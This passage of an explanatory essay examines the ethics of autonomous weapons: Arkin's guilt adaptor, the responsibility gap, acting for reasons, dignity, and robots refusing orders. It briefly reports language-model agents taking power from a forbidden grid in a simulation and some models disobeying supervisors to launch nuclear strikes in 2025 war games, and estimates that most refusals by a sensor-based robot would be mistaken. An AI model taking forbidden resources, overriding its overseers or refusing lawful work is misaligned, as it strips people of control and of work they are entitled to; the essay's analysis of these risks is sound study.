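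Taking away the most powerful weapon fixes some mistakes better than others. The governor normally tries the most effective weapon first, so with the bombs disabled, it switches to the missile. This helps if the bomb's blast was too large for the street, but not if the robot identified the wrong people, since a smaller weapon would kill them too.

Arkin claims in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that the adaptor changes a robot's behaviour in a way that "will lead to" fewer repetitions of the harmful event. The simulation doesn't establish this, since the helicopter killed non-combatants again in its next attack. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) wrote more cautiously that it "can lead to" such a reduction. To measure the effect, researchers would need to run many missions with and without the adaptor. They should also compare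 it with a plain rule, such as "stop after two attacks that harm civilians unexpectedly", which would have produced the same ending in this simulation. The adaptor has the advantage of accounting for the severity of each mistake.

### Harm the robot does not detect

In the simulation, the helicopter detected the damaged building but needed ground troops to find the bodies. Without the troops, the first attack would have added only 18.75 points (0.75 × 25). If every later attack did the same harm and nobody reported the dead, the helicopter would need six attacks, killing 12 people, to reach the maximum, compared with two attacks, killing four, with full reports.

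A wrong label is worse than a missing report, because the same error can cause a death and keep the adaptor from counting it. If the robot shoots a farmer because its classifier has labelled him a fighter, it may also record his body as that of a fighter. It would then count no unexpected non-combatant casualties and add no guilt, unless someone outside the robot corrected the record. Arkin's team acknowledged that self-monitoring depends on perception good enough to assess the damage.

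The robot also has to determine what damage its own weapon caused. If artillery hits a house a minute before the robot's missile lands next door, a simple comparison of expected and observed damage could attribute all the damage to the missile. Balkenius, Canamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a sensory motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents*, argued that sensitivity to social emotions requires an understanding of causation, which a robot might get by observing how people and objects affect each other. The adaptor's formula has no term for uncertainty about what caused the damage, so a robot could lose its weapons for harm it did not cause, or keep them after causing harm.

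### Whether the adaptor makes a robot harder to predict

The adaptor changes a robot's behaviour based on experience in the field, which is the kind of change that worried Lin and colleagues. But unlike most learning, which can add new behaviour, the adaptor only removes options. So if engineers have proved that the governor never lets the fully armed helicopter fire outside its zone, the proof still holds when the helicopter loses the use of its bombs after a mistake.

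The adaptor can also make only a few changes. It disables the helicopter's three classes of weapon in a fixed order, so the helicopter can have all three, the missiles and gun, the gun alone, or nothing. Testers could examine each of these four states, but not every setting of a network that keeps learning. They would still have to run the tests, because a robot that normally drops one bomb might fire four missiles after losing its bombs. Arkin and colleagues describe the system as becoming steadily less destructive, but the fixed order guarantees only that the remaining types of weapon are less destructive, not that the total harm is lower.

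Before the mission, a commander could work out that a robot with these settings will lose all its weapons after two detected mistakes like the first one, which limits the harm from a known kind of failure. But he couldn't know whether the helicopter could still protect his troops in the fifth hour, because that would depend on what happened in the first four. If someone sent him the current guilt value, he could see how close the robot was to its next limit.

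An enemy could exploit the mechanism by hiding civilians in military buildings until the robot disarmed itself. Fake reports of casualties might work too, with less risk to anyone. An operator could override the adaptor, but the same override would return the bombs to a robot that really was making mistakes.

### Guilt before an act and repair after it

People can also avoid harmful acts because they expect to feel guilty. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) describes this anticipation as a defence against temptation, and guilt itself as an urge to repair the harm. The adaptor neither anticipates guilt nor tries to repair harm, though other researchers have built agents that do something similar.

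*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds guilt into the reward a program learns from. The program estimates what its partner in a game expected to receive, φ. If the partner got a smaller amount, r, the program's reward falls by θ(φ − r), where θ is now its sensitivity to guilt. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a partner who expected 4 points and got 1 would reduce the program's reward by 1.5 points. The program can therefore learn to avoid leaving its partner with less than the partner expected.

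A weapon trained this way in a simulator might learn to avoid risky attacks before it had killed anyone. But the penalty would be only part of its reward, and a large enough reward for destroying a target could outweigh it. By contrast, a robot cannot drop a bomb that the adaptor has disabled, whatever the reward. Training can also change other behaviour, so there would no longer be any assurance that guilt only removes options.

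*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents needed power and could take it from a forbidden grid. Some had a simulated hormone, cortisol, that represented guilt. They broke the rule under pressure, as the other agents did, but then tried to make amends by apologising and offering to share their power. One agent tried to transfer power but failed because it was in the wrong place. A military robot could make amends in a useful way by calling a medic for the people it had wounded, but Arkin's prototype could only stop shooting.

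### Whether to call it guilt

One of these agents wrote, "I feel immense guilt for tapping the forbidden grid." This is poor evidence that it felt guilt, since language models learn from many human apologies. There is even less reason to think Arkin's helicopter feels guilt. In a footnote, Arkin and colleagues wrote that "guilt" refers only to the value of a variable and does not imply that the robot experiences anything.

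The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the idea of "machine guilt" on the grounds that human guilt is at least partly a way to correct errors, and that a machine could do the same without pain. The machine would need to represent that it had acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, then use both to revise its assessment of which actions are acceptable. The essay cites Arkin's software as a rudimentary example, and leaves open whether such a state is really guilt.

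The adaptor meets this functional standard only in part. It represents wrongdoing crudely, as excess damage, and seriousness as a number. But it doesn't revise the robot's assessment of any action, so the robot will estimate the damage from its next missile the same way as before. The review after the mission, which was not built, would have come closer to meeting the standard.

Critics can object that guilt without feeling or understanding is just a label. A guilty person understands that he has wronged someone. According to *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, his guilt is directed at his earlier judgment that the act was right, which he now rejects. Nothing in the adaptor corresponds to this. LaGrandeur raised the opposite worry, that a machine that truly felt guilt in all its degrees might suffer, which would make building it a moral problem in itself. This worry doesn't apply to the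 adaptor, because its guilt is only a running total.

Even if only function matters, guilt may be the wrong emotion. Arkin and colleagues distinguished guilt about an act from shame about oneself, and the 2023 work on guilt associates shame with withdrawal. The adaptor adds up separate acts until the robot as a whole is unfit to carry weapons, then withdraws it from the fighting. This is closer to shame, or to a court suspending a driving licence after too many offences.

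Arkin's team did not claim that the robot feels anything, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether the word "guilt" misleads people. An officer who hears that a robot feels guilty about its last attack may expect it to be more careful in the next one, but the adaptor only makes it less heavily armed.

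## Moral choice: can a machine that follows its program act ethically?

Some philosophers would object to using a combat robot even if it recognised civilians better than any soldier does and never broke the laws of war. They think a lawful killing can still be wrong because of how the decision was made, for example because nobody can answer for it. Imagining such a robot is a useful way to test their arguments, since better engineering cannot meet an objection that applies even to a robot that makes no mistakes.

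### Killing for the right reasons

Besides denying that moral judgment is codifiable, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raised an objection that would hold even if it were codifiable. It has two premises:

1. Anyone who decides to kill a person in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons.

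Some philosophers have concluded that letting a machine decide whom to kill is always wrong in some respect, even if it would choose exactly the same targets as a good soldier.

To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues described a racist who fights in a just war and kills only lawful targets, but does so out of hatred for the enemy's ethnic group, and a sociopath who follows the rules without caring about the people they protect. Neither soldier breaks the law, yet most people would be uneasy about sending them to fight. A robot feels no hatred, so it is closer to the sociopath. Purves and colleagues accepted that a few sociopaths get into any army, but thought it would be much worse for a country to recruit large numbers of them as a matter of policy. They thought deploying autonomous weapons would resemble that policy.

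The second premise depends on what it means to act for a reason. On one common account, a person who acts for a reason believes that something counts in favour of the act. For example, a soldier shoots a man because she believes he is about to throw a grenade. A robot fires when a number rises above a threshold, and Purves and colleagues denied that software has beliefs. A language model can now list considerations for and against an attack before it recommends one, but whether it acts on them as a person does depends partly on what a belief is, and making the software more accurate would not settle that.

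The first premise is easier to challenge. A conscript may fight because he fears prison, wants the pay or hates the enemy, but he still fights lawfully if he attacks only lawful targets and keeps civilian harm within legal limits. Lin and colleagues listed right intention among the traditional conditions for going to war, under which a country may fight to defend itself but not to seize oil. Purves and colleagues extended this condition to each act of killing, which is more than the law requires of soldiers.

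*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares robots with real soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to these soldiers, and that only ideal soldiers would be better than the weapon in this respect. The comparison depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. If that is as bad as killing from hatred, an army in which 5 percent of soldiers are driven by hatred is still better than an army of robots. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also rejects the claim that these weapons are impermissible in principle.

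Another reply is that the commander's reasons are enough. An officer who sends a robot to destroy a tank company has reasons for the attack, and the robot carries it out much as a shell would. This works as long as the robot attacks what the officer intended. If it kills a farmer because its learned classifier labeled him a soldier, nobody had a reason to kill him, since the officer's reason was for attacking soldiers. A gunner who makes the same mistake at least believes he is firing at a soldier. The reply would therefore be most convincing for a robot that never makes mistakes. Better engineering would strengthen the reply, but it could not give the robot reasons of its own.

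Purves and colleagues accepted that their objection, oddly, applies to a mine sophisticated enough to spare civilians but not to an ordinary landmine, which does not choose its victims. They replied that the objection is only one consideration and that the sophisticated mine could still be better overall. For the same reason, they did not argue for an absolute ban on autonomous weapons.

One of the three, Strawser, had defended remotely flown drones in 2010 with a principle of unnecessary risk, as the Blog of the APA explains. Roughly, a commander should not expose soldiers to lethal danger if a safer method would achieve the same just goal equally well. Purves and colleagues found a similar argument for autonomous weapons compelling, so their objection has to outweigh the lives of the soldiers whom robots would replace. They did not claim that it always would.

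### Nobody to blame

The argument about responsibility depends on unpredictability. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. An operating manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its user by describing how the machine will behave. A man who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

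A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias added that a machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors, so they are not simply a defect. He concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to take the blame, and called this the responsibility gap.

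Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow found problems with putting anyone on trial for the robot's attack:

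- The designers built the aircraft to learn from experience and act in ways they had not scripted, so they could neither predict nor control the attack.
- The commander sent the aircraft out, but it made its own decision, much as a disobedient soldier might.
- Nobody can punish the aircraft unless it can suffer. If it could suffer, its life would probably matter too, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would have no moral advantage.

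Sparrow's other premise is that an army may use a weapon only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. Matthias drew a different practical conclusion because he thought it unrealistic for society to give up learning machines.

Each argument applies to fewer robots than it may seem to. Matthias was writing about machines that change their own rules during use. If engineers freeze a robot's learning, the manual can state how often the robot failed in tests. Sparrow's case requires much more than learning: an aircraft with something like beliefs and values of its own. *Warfare* puts such a machine in a category beyond today's autonomous weapons and notes that none exists yet. For existing weapons, the encyclopedia entry suggests that the person who switches one on may be a better candidate for blame than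 the weapon, though blaming that person can seem unfair when the weapon acts unpredictably.

Sparrow's argument and the argument about reasons are also hard to use against the same robot. If the robot has no reasons of its own, it is a tool, and the obvious person to blame is whoever used it. If it does have reasons of its own, the second premise of Purves and colleagues is false. They acknowledged that their view directly contradicted Sparrow's on this point.

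### Answering for a known risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, called Sparrow's argument the most important one against killer robots, but rejected it. They compared robots with the children whom Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. A child soldier may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, and Kony could not have predicted each killing. He is responsible anyway, because he gave weapons to children who lacked the competence to use them properly. Simpson and Müller held that, for the same reason, commanders and politicians who deploy a partly autonomous robot are responsible for its unjust killings.

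They reply that unpredictability is a reason for blame. The owner of a savage dog cannot say whom it will bite, but he knows that it may bite someone, and he is at fault if he lets it loose in a market. A commander who deploys a robot without knowing how it will behave in a crowded town takes a similar risk. Matthias acknowledged something like this in a footnote, writing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers.

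The harder case is a robot whose risks the army has measured and kept low. Simpson and Müller compared it to a bridge, which has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses because someone drives a seven-ton lorry over it, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if a flood expected once in 300 years brings down a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame.

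For a robot, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the robot only in the conditions that level covers. Each would be to blame for failing in that duty, but some deaths would still be nobody's fault. If the best achievable robot attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and morality permitted its use, those non-combatants would die without anyone having done wrong. Someone might still owe their families compensation, as a drug company might owe a patient who suffers a rare side effect.

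Sparrow could reply that this concedes his point. He accepted that accidents happen in war, but rejected any weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether his condition requires someone to blame or only someone to answer for the death. He wrote that grieving relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why the person died. An officer who approved the robot could tell them, even if he had taken every reasonable precaution, but he would be explaining why he accepted a one-in-a-hundred risk, not why this particular person had to die.

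### When the risk is fair

Simpson and Müller still had to explain why civilians should accept a risk that robots impose on them to protect the other side's soldiers. They did not want to rely on saving the most lives, because that can be unfair. To show why, they borrowed an example from the philosopher James Lenman and added a policy of their own. In a population of 20 million, each person starts with a one in 500,000 chance of dying:

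| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Policy G leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argued that robots would resemble G if they endangered enemy civilians less than human troops would. Civilians would gain, though less than soldiers. The robots would also have to be as safe for civilians as technology allows.

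This reply makes the moral question partly empirical, and the evidence on learned classifiers suggests a complication. Suppose each of 10,000 civilians in a district has a one in 1,000 chance of being killed by human troops, for an expected ten deaths. Robots reduce the risk to one in 5,000 for 9,500 of them but raise it to one in 200 for the other 500, who are farmers whose tools the software can mistake for rifles. The expected number of deaths falls to 4.4, yet each farmer is five times as likely to die. Within the civilian population, using the robots resembles policy F. Simpson and Müller's own standard requires precautions for the sake of each person, so under that standard an army could not justify the robots to the farmers.

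Testers would therefore need error rates for different groups of civilians as well as an overall rate. If the robot kept learning, the groups at greatest risk could change from month to month. Freezing its learning, testing it on people with different clothes and tools, and restricting where it operates would help a commander know the risk he is imposing. Better engineering can thus largely answer the responsibility argument as it applies to today's weapons. It could not answer Sparrow's argument about a machine that chooses its own ends, and it might make such a machine more likely.

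### What the law could do

A state could also close the gap with a rule that the commanding officer is always responsible. Lin and colleagues considered this but thought it might be too simple, because if poor testing missed a design fault, the manufacturer or the official who bought the robot might deserve the blame. A strict rule would give victims someone to sue, but Simpson and Müller pointed out that such legal liability does not imply moral fault.

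IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of existing doctrines that might cover these cases. One doctrine, command responsibility, makes commanders liable if they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. It fits robots awkwardly because it requires a crime, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. *Warfare* gives the lack of a guilty mind as the basic reason that criminal law might not discourage reckless use of these weapons. An offence that covered the decision to deploy would be easier to prosecute, such as knowingly using a robot outside the conditions testers had approved.

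Blaming the robot itself would achieve less. The Gradient argues that useful military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately to it. This ability might help a robot correct its errors, but it would not give the families of Sparrow's prisoners anyone to hold to account.

### Dignity, shells and mines

Peter Asaro, a consultant to the Cal Poly study, and Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, made the best-known versions of the argument from dignity, in 2012 and 2013 respectively. The argument is that no machine should decide to kill a person, even if it never makes mistakes, because a machine can only process data about a person, and nobody should die by the decision of a process that cannot grasp what a life is.

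The argument has to be about the decision to kill, not the object that does the killing. It therefore doesn't rule out shells, which the laws of war allow even though they don't grasp anything either. The officer who orders the bombardment decides whom to kill, and she knows what it is to die.

Mines are a more difficult comparison, because nobody decides that a particular person will die. Sparrow condemned anti-personnel mines partly for this reason. He wrote that it is "mere accident" which civilians they kill, and that using them shows a profound disrespect for the value of an individual life. A supporter of the dignity argument can agree and condemn both mines and autonomous weapons, so the comparison broadens the argument without refuting it. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but this only weakly supports the argument, since the mines' record of maiming civilians is reason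 enough for a ban.

The widened argument is hard to limit to robots. An artillery officer may shell a wood because she expects 50 enemy soldiers to be in it, though she has not seen them and does not decide which of them will die. If her general decision respects their dignity, it is unclear why a commander's decision to send a robot against soldiers in the same wood would not. If it does not, then by the same argument most long-range bombardment is wrong, a conclusion few of the argument's supporters intended. *Robots and Respect* places the interesting cases between a sophisticated landmine and a machine with human-level intelligence, and a robot sent into the wood falls in that range.

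Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledged that critics have had difficulty explaining why it matters whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. They suggested that soldiers on opposing sides have an implicit contract in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only by other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they take. An army that sends a robot would break this contract. The argument would distinguish robots from artillery shells, but soldiers never signed such a contract, and one who had to choose might prefer to face an accurate robot than a barrage. The contract also does not cover civilians, who never gave up the right not to be attacked.

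Lin and colleagues briefly mentioned the worry that machines making ethical decisions might affront dignity. They replied that, without more detail, the fear of crossing some threshold into catastrophe looked like a slippery-slope fallacy. Their reply addresses predictions of catastrophe, but Heyns and Asaro objected to the killing itself, whatever it might lead to.

A person working with the machine might supply the understanding it lacks. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) discusses "centaur warfighting", in which teams combine a machine's precision with a human's awareness of the situation. Such a team meets the dignity objection if the human studies each target and decides to attack it, but hardly does if the human has two seconds to approve a list of 20. Sparrow expected machines to eventually take over even the decision to open fire, because faster combat may make a human operator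 a disadvantage.

### Obedience and the power to refuse

Lin and colleagues raised a further difficulty they called "slave morality". A robot that has to obey can choose how to carry out an order, but it cannot choose its goals. On a strict Kantian view, a moral agent must set its own ends, so such a robot has no ethics of its own, and any question about its ethics is about its commander's. Lin and colleagues did not think this made robot ethics pointless, because people still have to deal with the consequences of using the robot.

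The Blog of the APA accepts that these robots inherit their goals from people and concludes that they cannot commit war crimes, only malfunction or make mistakes. That conclusion counts against robots being moral agents, but it helps with the responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller conjectured that people stop being responsible for a system when it can decide on its own ends. If they are right, commanders remain responsible for robots because the robots lack moral choice. Giving robots that choice would answer the objection that they merely obey, but it would also create the kind of machine that worried Sparrow, one for whose actions nobody could fairly be held responsible.

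But a robot can refuse an order without choosing its own ends. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an officer orders a robot to attack a house that shelters insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through the walls and detect many children inside. Its instructions are to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. The order is legitimate as far as the officer knows, but the robot has better information. Lin and colleagues ask which of them should prevail, and who would be responsible for what happens next.

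In this case the robot could hold fire and send the officer its readings. She could cancel the attack or confirm it, but if she confirmed it, she could no longer say she had not known about the children. Such a refusal makes it easier to assign responsibility. It requires a working radio link, though, so designers would have to decide in advance what the robot does when an enemy jams the signal.

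How predictable a robot's refusals are depends on its grounds for refusing. If it refuses only to fire at listed hospitals, an officer can check the list before giving an order. If it refuses when it detects children, its refusals are only as predictable as its sensor readings. If it refuses whenever a learned model judges an order to be immoral, the officer may not know until the middle of a battle whether it will fight. A robot of this last kind would be the hardest to test, although it comes closest to having a conscience.

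Mistaken refusals would also weaken the safeguard. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 orders to attack a house would unlawfully kill children. The robot detects the children in 90 percent of those cases and wrongly reports children in 5 percent of the others. It will refuse 18 unlawful attacks and 49 lawful ones. Almost three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes, and officers who noticed this might start overruling all of them. Better sensors would help, so this part of the problem is an engineering problem.

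Letting a robot refuse orders is safest if it can only decline to fire, and can never fire against orders or ignore an order to stop. Such a robot may fail in its mission without adding a new way to kill people. Designers cannot assume that a system trained to use its own judgment will respect that limit. In the 2025 war games, some language models disobeyed their supervisor and launched nuclear strikes. A run-time monitor could enforce the limit instead.

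Lin and colleagues were also concerned about the effect on soldiers. Armies depend on people following legitimate orders, and letting robots refuse orders might expand the circumstances in which soldiers may refuse them, for better or worse. If a robot declined to attack the house and the officer then gave the same order to her troops, they would have good reason to ask what the robot had detected.
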